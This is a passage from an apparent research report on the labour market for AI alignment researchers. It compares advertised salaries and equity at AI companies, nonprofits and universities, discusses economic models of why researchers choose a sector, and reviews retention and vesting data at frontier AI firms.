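A few AI professors must earn far more than this. The association uses each department's average salary for a role, which obscures an exceptional offer to one person. Its figures also cover every computing speciality and the whole country. A professor in a cheap university town may live about as well as someone who earns much more in San Francisco.

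For many new PhDs, the realistic alternative to a company is a postdoc. Postdocs made up about half of the recent increase in computing graduates going into academia. Their median pay was $66,504, and Anthropic's lowest salary is more than five times that. However, a new graduate with little engineering experience might not get the Anthropic job.

The association describes the postdoc figure as nine months' pay too, which would be about $88,700 over a full year. GAO, the US government's audit office, found a median of only $62,200 for science and engineering postdocs federally funded through a university or other institution. Computing postdocs may earn more than others, but some departments probably reported a full year's pay instead of nine months'.

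PhD students earn the least. The median research assistant receives $27,450 for nine months, according to the Computing Research Association's *Graduate Support*. That would be $36,600 over a full year, close to GAO's median of $36,000 for graduate researchers. In computer science, private universities pay research assistants about $39,000 for nine months and public ones about $26,000. A student who leaves early for an AI company could earn ten times as much.

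| Employer and job | Location | Date | Annual pay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment science | San Francisco | March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | Salary, with shares extra |
| OpenAI, alignment oversight | San Francisco | May 2026 | $250,000–$445,000 | Base salary, with shares and any bonus extra |
| OpenAI, misalignment research | San Francisco | April 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 | Base salary, with shares and any bonus extra |
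| OpenAI, frontier risk mitigations | San Francisco | Undated | $295,000–$445,000 | Shares extra |
| OpenAI, safety oversight | San Francisco | Undated | $380,000–$500,000 | Base salary, with shares and any bonus extra |
| OpenAI, robustness and safety training | San Francisco | Undated | $380,000–$500,000 | Base salary, with shares and any bonus extra |
| OpenAI, agent safety | San Francisco | September 2026 | $380,000–$500,000 | Shares extra |
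| METR, technical staff | Berkeley | March 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 | Salary |
| Redwood Research on 80,000 Hours, empirical researcher | San Francisco Bay Area | Undated | $350,000–$850,000 | Unclear |
| Transluce, research scientist or engineer | San Francisco | Undated | $250,000–$500,000 | Salary, with benefits extra |
| FAR AI, research lead | Berkeley, Singapore or remote | 2026 | $170,000–$270,000 | Salary |
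| FAR AI, senior research engineer | Berkeley or remote | Undated | $150,000–$250,000 | Salary |
| FAR AI, research scientist | Berkeley or remote | Undated | $120,000–$190,000 | Salary |
| Apollo Research, on the Effective Altruism website | London | Undated | £100,000–£200,000 | Salary, with shares extra |
| New assistant professor, Computing Research Association | US | July 2025 | $128,000 (median) | Nine months |
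| Postdoc, Computing Research Association | US | July 2025 | $66,504 (median) | Officially nine months |
| PhD research assistant, Computing Research Association | US | 2025–26 | $27,450 (median) | Nine months |

### What the shares add

Total compensation combines salary with everything else an employer pays in a year:

**total compensation = base salary + bonus + (value of the share grant ÷ years of vesting)**

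Vesting is the schedule by which granted shares become the employee's own. A $1 million share grant that vests evenly over four years adds $250,000 a year to the employee's pay.

Anthropic doesn't advertise the size of its share grants, but a professor's comment allows a rough guess. In *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025), Larry Birnbaum, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, says that PhDs in corporate research can make as much as five times a professor's salary, which averages $155,000. If an alignment researcher at Anthropic earned five times that average, or $775,000, with a salary of $425,000 and no bonus, the shares would be worth $350,000 a year. Over four years, a common vesting period, the grant would be worth $1.4 million.

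This estimate is shaky because Birnbaum's 2025 comment gave a high figure for corporate researchers in general. The real grants could easily be half or twice as large. The table compares the resulting totals with the midpoints at METR ($394,500) and FAR AI ($155,000 for a research scientist), neither of which grants shares.

| How the shares turn out | Anthropic, total a year | More than METR | Multiple of METR | Multiple of FAR AI |
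|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | $425,000 | $30,500 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Worth half their grant value | $600,000 | $205,500 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Worth their grant value | $775,000 | $380,500 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Worth double their grant value | $1,125,000 | $730,500 | 2.9 | 7.3 |

Anthropic's salaries are only about 8% higher than METR's. METR also matches staff retirement contributions, up to 8% of salary. The match could be worth about $31,600, enough to cancel out the salary difference, but legal limits on contributions would reduce it, and Anthropic has benefits of its own.

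Nearly all of Anthropic's pay advantage over METR therefore comes from the shares, so how big the gap looks to someone depends largely on how well they expect Anthropic to do. But even if the shares became worthless, Anthropic would still pay almost three times as much as FAR AI.

The midpoint of Redwood's pay range, $600,000, equals Anthropic's total pay with the shares counted at half their value. If Redwood does hire researchers at around that level, some people could leave a frontier company for a nonprofit without losing much pay. But most of Redwood's staff could be near the bottom of the range.

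The comparison is different for researchers who give a lot to charity. Under the Future of Life Institute's donation pledge, a fellow earning $775,000 at Anthropic would keep $387,500, slightly less than METR's midpoint, so the pledge would eliminate the financial advantage in this example. But Anthropic offers to match some donations of shares, so a researcher who planned to give the shares away anyway could direct more money to charity than the shares were worth.

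These figures are all before tax. Because the US taxes high incomes at higher rates, the gap in take-home pay would be somewhat smaller.

### Why private shares are hard to value

Staff who leave usually lose any shares that haven't vested. Someone with the $1.4 million grant who left after two years would keep half, or $700,000 at the original share price. At many companies, nothing vests in the first year, so a researcher who left after 11 months would have earned barely more than at METR.

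Vested shares in a private company can also be hard to sell, because there is no public market for them and the company can usually block a sale. Google DeepMind staff can normally sell vested shares within days because its parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded. An Anthropic researcher whose shares are worth the same on paper may have to wait years. Someone with student debt or a house to buy could reasonably prefer a smaller sum in cash.

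Some private companies let staff sell shares through a tender offer, in which the company buys the shares or arranges for investors to buy them. The company sets the timing, the price, who can take part and how much they can sell. Suppose the researcher in the example has $350,000 of vested shares after a year, and the company lets staff sell 20% of them. The researcher would get $70,000 in cash and still hold $280,000 in shares. Including salary, the researcher would receive $495,000 in cash for the year. That is about $100,000 more than at METR, compared with $380,500 more if all the vested shares are counted. Anthropic doesn't state in its job advert how often staff can sell or how much.

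A company's valuation is only a rough guide to what its employees' shares are worth. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. If that valuation includes the new money, investors bought about 14% of the company, and everyone else's stake shrank by the same proportion. The new cash alone would then have added $122 billion to the valuation without making any existing share worth more. Investors also often have a right to get their money back before employees get anything, which matters if the company does badly.

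A stock-market listing would solve some of these problems, and IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI was planning one. Listed shares have a daily public price, and staff can eventually sell them without waiting for a tender offer. Staff usually have to keep their shares for some months after the listing, though, and the price could fall in that time. For someone who joined at the $852 billion valuation, OpenAI would be worth $426 billion in the half-value case and about $1.7 trillion in the double-value case, if the number of shares stayed the same.

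The shares also tie much of an employee's wealth to the company that pays their salary. If the company ran into trouble, they might lose their salary and the value of their shares at once. For cautious people, this makes $350,000 in shares worth less than $350,000 in cash, so the half-value row may be closer to how they would value the offer. Someone who expects AI companies to keep growing quickly might think even the double-value row is too low.

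Share prices can also create large pay differences between colleagues. Two researchers with the same salary and share grants originally worth the same amount could have very different total pay if only one joined before the company's value doubled. Surveys of pay at AI companies would need to ask when people joined and whether they valued their shares at the original or current price.

Nonprofits and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute have no shares to grant. They can raise salaries, as METR has, but they can't offer a stake that might later be worth several times its original value. FAR AI tells applicants who need "equity in a rapidly growing startup" that a for-profit lab may suit them better.

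### The bidding for star researchers in 2025

The most famous AI pay offers have little to do with ordinary alignment jobs. Sternlicht describes reports in June 2025 that Meta was offering seven- and eight-figure pay to some highly experienced AI researchers. Other reports that year described offers of up to nine figures for a few people. The offers were mainly for researchers who could make Meta's models more capable, and Sternlicht gives no example of a safety researcher who received one.

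An eight-figure offer is at least $10 million, or 20 times the top of Anthropic's advertised range for alignment, though this comparison is misleading if the offer combines several years of pay and shares. Spread over four years, $10 million would be $2.5 million a year, about three times the $775,000 in the Anthropic example. This large gap mostly reflects the difference between a star and an ordinary researcher rather than between capabilities and safety work.

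Offers to people starting out are more relevant to alignment graduates. Sternlicht reports that a University of Chicago PhD student with no professional experience dropped out to take a "high six-figure" job at ByteDance, and that total pay for new PhDs at hedge funds can exceed $1 million. Alignment PhDs who are good at machine learning could probably compete for some of these jobs, so they may be giving up money even when they join a frontier company's safety team. However, these examples describe the most sought-after graduates and come from conversations with professors, who probably remember the most striking cases.

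Bidding for star capabilities researchers could also have raised the pay of alignment researchers indirectly. Sternlicht suggests that it may be raising salaries for new PhDs. Consistent with this, Anthropic increased its alignment salaries sometime between May 2025 and March 2026, but it might have done so anyway as it grew, and we can't tell which from the job adverts. If competition for capabilities researchers does raise safety salaries, nonprofits that want to keep pace with the companies will have to pay more, even when nobody is bidding for their staff.

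## How far does pay decide which sector a researcher chooses?

Pay probably draws some alignment researchers into AI companies, but the size of the pay gap doesn't show how many. Some people would join a company for the same money, some would turn down twice their current salary, and others would accept an offer but never get one. Much of the evidence comes from other fields or from AI researchers in general, so applying it to alignment researchers involves some guesswork.

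### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a researcher has two offers, one from an AI company and one from an outside employer such as a nonprofit or a university. The researcher stays outside if:

**outside pay + m > company pay**

Here m is the yearly value, in dollars, that the researcher puts on the outside job's independence, freedom to publish and mission. Someone with an m of $100,000 would stay outside if the company paid $80,000 more, but would leave if it paid $120,000 more.

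The effect of a pay gap depends on how much researchers differ in m, the extra pay each would need to choose a company. In a hypothetical case where m is spread evenly from $0 to $400,000, 37.5% of researchers would choose companies at a gap of $150,000, and 75% would at a gap of $300,000. Each extra $10,000 would add another 2.5% of all researchers.

Real values of m are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If most people's m were close to $200,000, raising the pay gap from $150,000 to $250,000 would change nearly everyone's choice, but raising it again to $350,000 would change hardly anyone's. So even a good estimate of how researchers responded to one pay rise might not predict how they would respond to the next.

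People also disagree about how big the gap is, because most of Anthropic's pay advantage over METR is in shares. In the invented case, only 8% of researchers would choose Anthropic if they counted just the $30,500 difference between the two midpoint salaries, but 95% would if they counted the estimated $380,500 difference with shares included. Two people with the same m could therefore choose differently just because one expects Anthropic to do well. The same amount of money also probably matters more to a postdoc than to someone who already earns $400,000 at a nonprofit.

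For alignment researchers, m can be negative, although economists usually assume it is positive because scientists give something up when they join a company. A researcher may think that safety work does the most good inside the companies that train the most capable models, where the results can directly change how a model is built. That person would take the company job for equal pay and might accept a pay cut.

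Suppose m, the extra pay a researcher would need to join a company, were spread evenly from −$100,000 to $300,000. A quarter of researchers would then join companies at equal pay, 62.5% would join if companies paid $150,000 more, and all would join if companies paid $300,000 more. A high share of researchers at companies therefore wouldn't prove that money had attracted them, since some would have joined at equal pay.

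The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, thinks joining one of these companies does net harm. Two researchers who care only about reducing the risks from AI could therefore have values of m with opposite signs, depending on which view they find more convincing.

### Self-selection

The pay gap between company staff and researchers who stay outside companies is a poor measure of what those researchers give up, because they aren't a random sample of the field. They may care more about independence, or companies may have been less keen to hire them.

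Boudou, who studies the careers of PhDs in science and engineering, notes that most people work in only one sector, so there is no record of how they would have done in the other. They also choose their sector partly for reasons that don't appear in the data, so comparing people with similar qualifications isn't enough.

Suppose company researchers earn $500,000 a year on average and nonprofit researchers earn $200,000. If companies would have paid the nonprofit researchers only $350,000, because their skills were less useful there, those researchers are giving up $150,000 a year rather than the full $300,000 gap. The gap could also understate what they give up, if the strongest researchers tend to stay outside companies.

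In *How much does it cost to be a scientist?*, Balsmeier and Pellens (2016) found that the wage gap between academia and industry shrank from 28% to 13% once they accounted for self-selection and differences in personal characteristics, so more than half of the apparent gap came from differences between the people in each sector.

They also found that academics could expect a higher wage in industry if they spent more time on development, and a lower one if they spent more time on research. If the same is true in alignment, someone who builds software for testing models gives up more pay by staying outside industry than someone who works on theory.

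Self-selection can't explain the whole pay gap in alignment, because advertised salaries are set for the job, not the person. A postdoc hired for the Anthropic position would earn at least the advertised minimum of $350,000. But many postdocs wouldn't get that job, and its salary doesn't show what they could earn elsewhere in industry.

### Do scientists accept lower pay in order to publish?

A compensating differential is the extra pay a worker demands for a job's unpleasant features, or the pay they give up for its pleasant ones. Dangerous jobs, for example, usually have to pay more. In studying scientists, economists have focused particularly on the freedom to publish.

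The effect of pay on researchers' choice of sector is hard to measure because employers offer the best candidates both more money and more freedom. Suppose a company offers one scientist $100,000 if she can't publish and $90,000 if she can, and offers a stronger scientist $40,000 more in each case. If the first chooses not to publish and the second chooses to publish, the one who publishes earns $30,000 more. Comparing their salaries would make publishing seem to come with higher pay, even though it lowers each scientist's offer by $10,000.

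*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compares the job offers received by postdoctoral biologists who had more than one. Among each person's offers, the more scientific jobs tended to pay less. This remained true when Stern left out academic jobs, so it wasn't only because universities pay less than companies. But the result depended on comparing offers made to the same person, which suggests that simpler salary comparisons can be badly misleading.

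Stern's method measures the discount in the market, which isn't the same as the average scientist's m. In the invented case where m ranges from $0 to $400,000, the average m is $200,000, but companies that need 37.5% of researchers have to pay only $150,000 extra. That is what it takes to attract the last person they need, so most of those who joined would have come for less, and those who stayed outside would have required more.

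To see how much these preferences vary, Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs. Some were unwilling to give up publishing at almost any salary. But over a third of those most likely to seek research jobs in industry would have given it up for no extra pay.

For *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in how much they allowed researchers to publish. The difference between a person's answers measures, in salary, how much that person values publishing.

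The median scientist in the larger survey wanted an 18% higher salary to take a job that didn't let them publish, according to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015). 24% of respondents put no value on publishing. These answers were hypothetical, and people may give up publishing for less when they have a real offer.

The two results are compatible, although Sauermann and Roach's title sounds like a rebuttal. Employers can offer lower pay for jobs with more scientific freedom even if many scientists don't care about that freedom, because those scientists can take the other jobs.

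The variation helps companies that want to keep results secret, since they can hire people who don't mind. But Sauermann and Roach found that scientists who rated their own ability highly, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more pay in exchange for giup publishing. A company could therefore fill most of its jobs fairly cheaply but still have to pay a lot, or allow publication, to attract the strongest researchers.

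As a rough illustration, 18% of METR's midpoint salary is about $71,000. That is more than twice the difference between METR's and Anthropic's midpoint salaries, but less than a fifth of the estimated difference when shares are included. Someone who cares about publishing might therefore stay at METR if they ignored the shares, but probably wouldn't if they counted their full estimated value.

This comparison overstates what alignment researchers give up, because those at companies do publish, though they may publish less. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, found that three years after moving to industry, AI academics were writing 64% fewer papers a year, compared with academics who had changed universities. They also received far more patents. Some may have lost the freedom to publish, and others may have preferred other work.

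Publishing is also only one part of m, and the mission may matter more to alignment researchers. The same method could measure this by asking each researcher for the lowest salary they would accept to do the same research at Anthropic, at METR and at a university. The MATS survey's finding that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend is much weaker evidence, because working unpaid for a few months is very different from accepting lower pay for a whole career.

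### What AI PhDs want from a job

In a CSET survey, *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) asked 254 AI PhDs about a wider range of motives. The respondents had written AI-related theses at top US universities between 2014 and 2018. They responded between November 2019 and January 2020, and only 11% of those invited completed the survey.

About half of respondents said that salary was extremely important, and about half said the same of location and of social impact. More respondents, between 64% and 70%, said so of each of four other factors: opportunities for growth, colleagues and professional culture, interesting technical challenges, and the ability to pursue their own research interests.

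Pay could decide many choices between universities and large companies even if everyone ranked it fifth in importance, behind factors such as research freedom and good colleagues. A factor can be very important to people and still not affect which sector they choose, if both sectors offer it. Respondents thought that both sectors offered interesting technical challenges and opportunities for growth. Salary was the only factor on which they rated academic jobs as unattractive, and it was one of the two on which they rated large companies most attractive.

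People may also be reluctant to tell a researcher that they chose a job for the money. That would make salary look less important than it is.

The survey suggests that nonprofits had more trouble attracting researchers than universities did. 34% of respondents were at least somewhat likely to consider a nonprofit job, compared with 75% for academia and 68% for a large company. Government was lowest, at 31%. Respondents rated nonprofits highly for social impact and colleagues, but poorly for pay. Fewer than one in five had ever heard from a recruiter about a nonprofit or government job, so some may have ruled these employers out without knowing much about them.

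These results are a poor guide to how willing alignment researchers are to work at METR or Redwood Research today. Few respondents in 2019 would have had in mind a nonprofit that pays about as much as an AI company. Alignment researchers also seem much more willing to work for nonprofits than AI PhDs in general are, judging by the third of CHAI's former students who do.

Other surveys support the idea that people choose a sector according to their preferences. Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science?* that PhD students who preferred industry cared more about salary and access to resources, and had a weaker "taste for science", than those who preferred academia. The finding doesn't show whether those preferences affected where the students went to work.

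In a later study, *Academia or Industry?* (2024, preliminary draft), Roach and Sauermann followed more than 3,000 science and engineering PhD students into full-time work. They report that the students' stated preferences, rather than their ability, explained who went into industry instead of a tenure-track post. Among those who stayed in academia, ability strongly predicted who got a tenure-track job.

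This is good evidence that companies don't mainly hire people who failed to become professors. It is weaker evidence against pay as a motive, because students who say they would like to work for a company know that companies pay more. Their preference could come from an interest in applied research, a wish to earn more, or both.

### Compute, colleagues, visas and job security

Companies have attractions besides pay, and each lowers m. The most obvious is access to computing power and the company's own models. Some alignment research needs this access because it involves training large models or examining unreleased ones.

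Access to computing and data was among the factors that respondents to the CSET survey least often called extremely important. That may have changed since 2020, as the most capable models now cost much more to train. But MATS fellows can now get about as much money for computing as Anthropic's fellows, so the companies' clearest remaining advantage is access to their internal models. That access matters a lot for some projects and hardly at all for others.

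Colleagues may matter more than compute. A researcher who wants to work with a particular team has to go where that team is, so if several leading researchers move to one company, others may follow. High pay could start such a move, and colleagues could keep it going after the pay gap narrowed. Researchers who followed the team would truthfully say that they hadn't come for the money, even if pay had drawn the colleagues they followed.

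Visas affect some people's choices much more than others'. Among international PhDs who had stayed to work in the US, 44% told Aiken and colleagues that immigration was one of their most important considerations when choosing a job after the PhD, compared with none of the US citizens. The international graduates were also more likely to choose salary (61%, compared with 41% of the citizens). A researcher who needs a sponsor may pick the employer with the best immigration lawyers, and this will often be a company that also pays well. Looking only at pay and destinations would therefore overstate how much pay influences researchers' choices.

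Job security may matter as much as pay. In a survey published by the AI company G42, 70% of AI professionals rated job security as very important and 68% said the same of competitive salary and benefits. Security could draw alignment researchers toward companies or away from them, because a permanent company job is more secure than a series of six-month grants but less secure than a tenured professorship. An independent researcher who seems drawn to a company by its pay may be drawn partly by the security of a contract.

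Some people avoid the choice by working in both sectors. About 12% of respondents to the CSET survey had two affiliations, and nearly half of those combined a university with a company. Fortune reports that before ChatGPT, companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta often let established academics keep a part-time university post.

Bari of New York University says these arrangements have become less common as competition for talent has grown, though other professors told Fortune that nothing has changed. If Bari is right, more researchers now have to choose between the two jobs, and a pay gap that once led professors to work part-time for a company may now lead them to leave the university altogether.

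### What happened when industry pay rose

Akcigit and colleagues linked publication records to US government data on earnings and employers for 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. This let them study the jobs researchers actually took, rather than relying on survey answers about what they would do.

Pay for top AI researchers rose much more in industry than in academia. In 2015 dollars, the top 1% in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021. Pay for the top 1% in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000 over the same period, so the gap grew about fivefold. These figures leave out stock options that researchers hadn't yet exercised, so the true gap was probably larger.

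Through the 2010s and into the early 2020s, the yearly share of academic AI researchers who left for industry rose by about half, from 2.2% to 3.4%. This is much less than the fivefold growth in the pay gap, but that growth is measured over a longer period, from 2001, and most academics would never have earned $1.94 million. Among men, the average pay gap between industry and academia roughly tripled, from $21,000 in 2001–2010 to $65,000 in 2011–2021. Among women, it rose from $9,000 to $36,000.

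Even at the higher rate, nearly 97% of academic AI researchers stayed in a given year. This could mean that most strongly preferred academia, or that few had offers. But if 3.4% left every year and nobody returned, about 29% would be gone after ten years.

Akcigit and colleagues also found that earnings rose 63% more for academics who moved to industry than for academics of the same age and field who changed universities. Among scientists in all fields, the figure was 23%. This method is better than comparing average pay in the two sectors because it follows the same people before and after they move. But it covers only people who chose to leave, many of whom probably had unusually good offers, so the typical academic who stayed may have given up less than 63%.

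The study counts every employer that isn't a university or college as industry, which is awkward for alignment. An academic who left to join the nonprofit METR would count as moving to industry, just like one who joined OpenAI. The figures are therefore a better measure of departures from universities than of how strongly AI companies attract researchers.

The study also can't separate pay from the other things that changed. After 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer design behind today's language models, the yearly rate at which young AI academics left for large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while moves to other firms stayed flat. The large firms offered high pay, but they also had the data and computing power to use the new design, so the work itself may have attracted people as much as the salary.

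Isolating the effect of pay would require an employer to raise salaries while its work, colleagues and computing stayed the same. METR's large pay rise since 2024 comes fairly close. If METR has kept records of which candidates declined its offers and where they went instead, it could check whether it now loses fewer candidates to AI companies. The test would be imperfect because METR has changed in other ways since 2024.

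### Wanting to move and getting an offer

Many people who would like to work for a company can't get a job at one, and others get offers they don't want. The simple model, in which everyone has two offers, leaves this out.

In the winter of 2019–20, Dreier, Goethner and Lawson asked 469 scientists in the German state of Thuringia whether they intended to move to the private sector and whether their research had brought them any job offers since 2015 (*Matching or Clashing*, 2025). In June 2023, they looked up where all the scientists worked.

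| Group | Share of scientists |
|---|---|
| Little intention to leave, no offer | 38.8% |
| Strong intention to leave, no offer | 28.1% |
| Little intention to leave, had an offer | 17.7% |
| Strong intention to leave, had an offer | 15.4% |

About 132 (65%) of the 204 scientists who were keener than average to leave had received no offer. Just over half of the 155 scientists who had received an offer had little intention of leaving. By 2023, 54 of the 469 scientists had moved to the private sector.

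Wanting to leave was the best predictor of who left. An offer made scientists who already wanted to leave more likely to do so. But those least likely to leave had received an offer and didn't want to go, so an offer alone did little to change people's minds. In the model, these scientists probably had a high m, and the companies hadn't offered enough to outweigh it.

Only 3.6% of the sample worked in mathematics or computer science, and German scientists probably weren't choosing between $200,000 and $700,000. Some of the offers also came from recruitment agencies. Much larger offers might have persuaded more of the scientists. Still, the results show that many scientists receive no offer and many aren't interested, and data on where researchers go to work don't distinguish between the two.

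The same problem affects any attempt to estimate m from where alignment researchers work. Suppose the pay gap is $300,000, so that 75% of researchers in the invented case would accept a company job, but only half of them get an offer. Then 37.5% join, the same share as if everyone had an offer and the gap were only $150,000. Someone who saw only the $300,000 gap and the 37.5% would greatly overestimate how much researchers care about independence.

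This is likely to be a serious problem in alignment, because many fellows who wanted company jobs seem never to have received an offer.

### Testing the pay account against 2022–2024

Industry's share of new AI PhDs fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024, although company offers to AI researchers were probably rising. This suggests that pay alone doesn't decide where they go. The rise in offers is partly a guess, because the earnings data from Akcigit and colleagues end in 2021 and the reports of enormous offers date from 2025.

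The simplest version of the pay explanation therefore looks wrong, but pay could still matter a great deal to individual graduates. Stanford HAI's counts show that industry hired about the same number of new AI PhDs each year while the total grew. To keep its 77% share, industry would have had to hire about 342 people in 2024, 54 more than it did. If companies had a limited number of openings, the additional graduates had to go elsewhere, even if they wanted a company salary.

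In an invented example with the same spread of m, from $0 to $400,000, companies have 30 openings each year.

| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 80 | 120 |
| Pay gap | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Graduates who would accept a company job | 30 | 90 |
| Company openings | 30 | 30 |
| Graduates who join a company | 30 | 30 |
| Industry's share | 37.5% | 25% |

In the example, the pay gap doubles and industry's share falls by a third. Pay still matters to every graduate, because nobody would join a company if there were no gap.

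One problem with this explanation is that a company with 90 willing candidates for 30 jobs has no need to raise its pay, unless it wants particular people whom its rivals also want. That fits the bidding for star researchers, but it suggests that pay for ordinary new PhDs may have risen much less than the headlines implied. If so, the pay gap between sectors may barely have changed for most graduates, which would make 2022 to 2024 a weak test of whether pay draws researchers to companies.

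Limits on hiring seem the likelier cause, because they would also explain why more computing graduates were still looking for work in 2024. A rise in m, because graduates began to see company jobs as less secure or to value open research more, wouldn't explain that. This is an inference from the totals, which don't show how many graduates applied to companies or turned down their offers.

Industry's share of all computing PhDs recovered in 2025, the same year that companies made their largest pay offers. But companies also seem to have hired more people. Either the offers or the extra hiring could have raised the share, so the recovery doesn't show how far pay decides which sector researchers choose.

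Data on declined offers would help separate the effect of pay from the effect of companies making more offers. If pay strongly affects people's choices, the share of graduates who decline company offers should fall as the pay gap grows, even in years when companies make fewer offers.

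## Do researchers who join companies stay, and do they stay in safety?

Across all staff, most people who join a leading AI company are still there two years later, and many of those who leave go to a rival. Nobody seems to publish a retention rate for safety researchers specifically, or to track how many of them move into capabilities work. Unvested shares give people a strong reason to stay, but some have left anyway, including a researcher who quit Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested.

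### Alumni in capabilities work

Both available estimates are low. In MATS's 2024 survey, 1.4% of respondents worked on capabilities, and about 4.5% of the 647 fellows in the LinkedIn analysis were at frontier companies but not explicitly on a safety team.

The MATS figure represents one person and depends on how alumni label their own work. That is hard for someone who does both alignment and pretraining, as one alumnus did at Anthropic. About 85 alumni never replied, so the true share could be from 0.6% to 55%. It is probably near the low end, but people who have moved into capabilities work may be the least keen to tell an alignment programme about it.

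The LinkedIn figure comes from a quick judgement by eye, and job titles are a poor guide to what people do. One MATS alumnus was about to join Anthropic to do alignment research, but with the title "Member of Technical Staff", which many AI companies give to engineers of all kinds. Someone skimming profiles could easily have counted that person as working outside safety. The 4.5% could also include people in policy or security jobs, but it leaves out anyone doing capabilities work at a smaller company, and the 647 include policy and journalism fellows, who were never likely to build models.

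Both figures are snapshots, so they can't show whether someone joined a safety team and later left it for other work, as sometimes happens. Lilian Weng, for example, led safety work at OpenAI before she co-founded the startup Thinking Machines Lab. In July 2026 she announced she was leaving the startup, and days later The Information reported she was rejoining OpenAI to work on getting AI systems to improve future ones, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

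A company can also reorganise its safety staff. When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, it said it was integrating the group into its other research. A researcher who moved to another team could have kept doing the same work, or kept the same job title while doing something quite different.

### Retention at AI companies

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many employees at each company stayed at least two years. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies.

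| Company | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | Technical staff hired for each one who left (Zeki, in Nolan) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

If people left at a steady rate, 80% retention over two years would mean that about 11% of Anthropic's staff left each year. The equivalent for OpenAI is 18%.

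Anthropic's 80% retention figure covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) says Anthropic and OpenAI are too small and too young for their retention to be assessed easily. Anthropic has since grown from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, so at least 82% of its staff had been there for less than two years and are not covered by the 80% figure.

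Zeki's ratios are easy to misread because they depend on hiring as well as leaving. Suppose two companies each have 100 researchers and each lose ten in a year. If one hires 220 people and the other hires 20, their ratios of hires to departures are 22 and 2, even though their staff are equally likely to leave.

Nolan also gives growth rates, which allow a rough correction. Technical staff have grown by 152% a year at Anthropic since 2022 and by 97% at OpenAI. If both companies grew at those rates in 2025, the ratios imply that Anthropic lost about seven people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI about 21. OpenAI's loss rate would then be three times Anthropic's, rather than four times.

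People who leave one company often stay in industry. Of the technical staff who left DeepMind over the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. At least 60% therefore stayed at large AI companies, and some of the rest started new ones. Retention at a single company therefore understates retention in industry as a whole.

Neither dataset separates safety staff from everyone else. The closest thing to a rate for safety staff is a small count in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, from May 2024. Of the ten people who contributed to OpenAI's December 2023 announcement of grants for safety research, not counting administrative and communications staff, only three were still at the company five months later. At OpenAI's average departure rate, fewer than one of the ten would have left in that time. But the count followed a leadership crisis, Transformer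 chose it to illustrate an exodus, and the ten included the heads of OpenAI's nonprofit and social impact work. It is good evidence that this group left unusually fast, but a poor guide to safety teams in other years.

### How vesting holds people in place

Vesting makes leaving much more expensive at some times than at others. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left early, told Mills (2026) in *Scoop* that new Anthropic employees have to stay six months before any shares vest.

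If the $1.4 million grant from the earlier estimate of Anthropic's pay vests evenly over four years, with the first six months' shares held back until the end of that period, someone who leaves after four months gets no shares. Someone who stays two more months gets $175,000 worth, and each month after that adds about $29,000. If money matters to people's decisions, few should leave just before six months, and more should leave just after.

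A rising share price gives researchers more reason to stay. If the shares triple in value, the same researcher earns about $87,500 in shares for each extra month, while a new employer would normally offer a grant at today's price. Long-serving staff at a successful company can therefore have more to lose by leaving than recent recruits do, even though they are already richer.

Vested shares can also affect what people say after they leave. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese blog post, summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reports that a company may let leavers keep their vested shares only if they agree not to disparage it. Such terms don't stop anyone from resigning, but people could lose their shares if they criticise the company when explaining why they left.

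Some companies use contracts as well as shares to keep researchers. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's rivals were trying to retain elite researchers with strict noncompetes, which bar people from joining a competitor for a time. A noncompete might make a university or nonprofit more attractive to someone who has already decided to leave.

### What a share sale or listing changes

Until recently, Anthropic's staff had few chances to sell their shares. In April 2026, current and former employees were among the shareholders who sold about $4.66 billion of stock in a tender offer, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). On 19 November, Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to list on a stock market, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Staff could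 sell 10% of their shares that day, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Eligible holders can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results.

These limits also apply to former employees, so they delay the money but give little reason to stay. A researcher who has sold enough shares to buy a house and pay off debts can more easily afford to work at a nonprofit or university.

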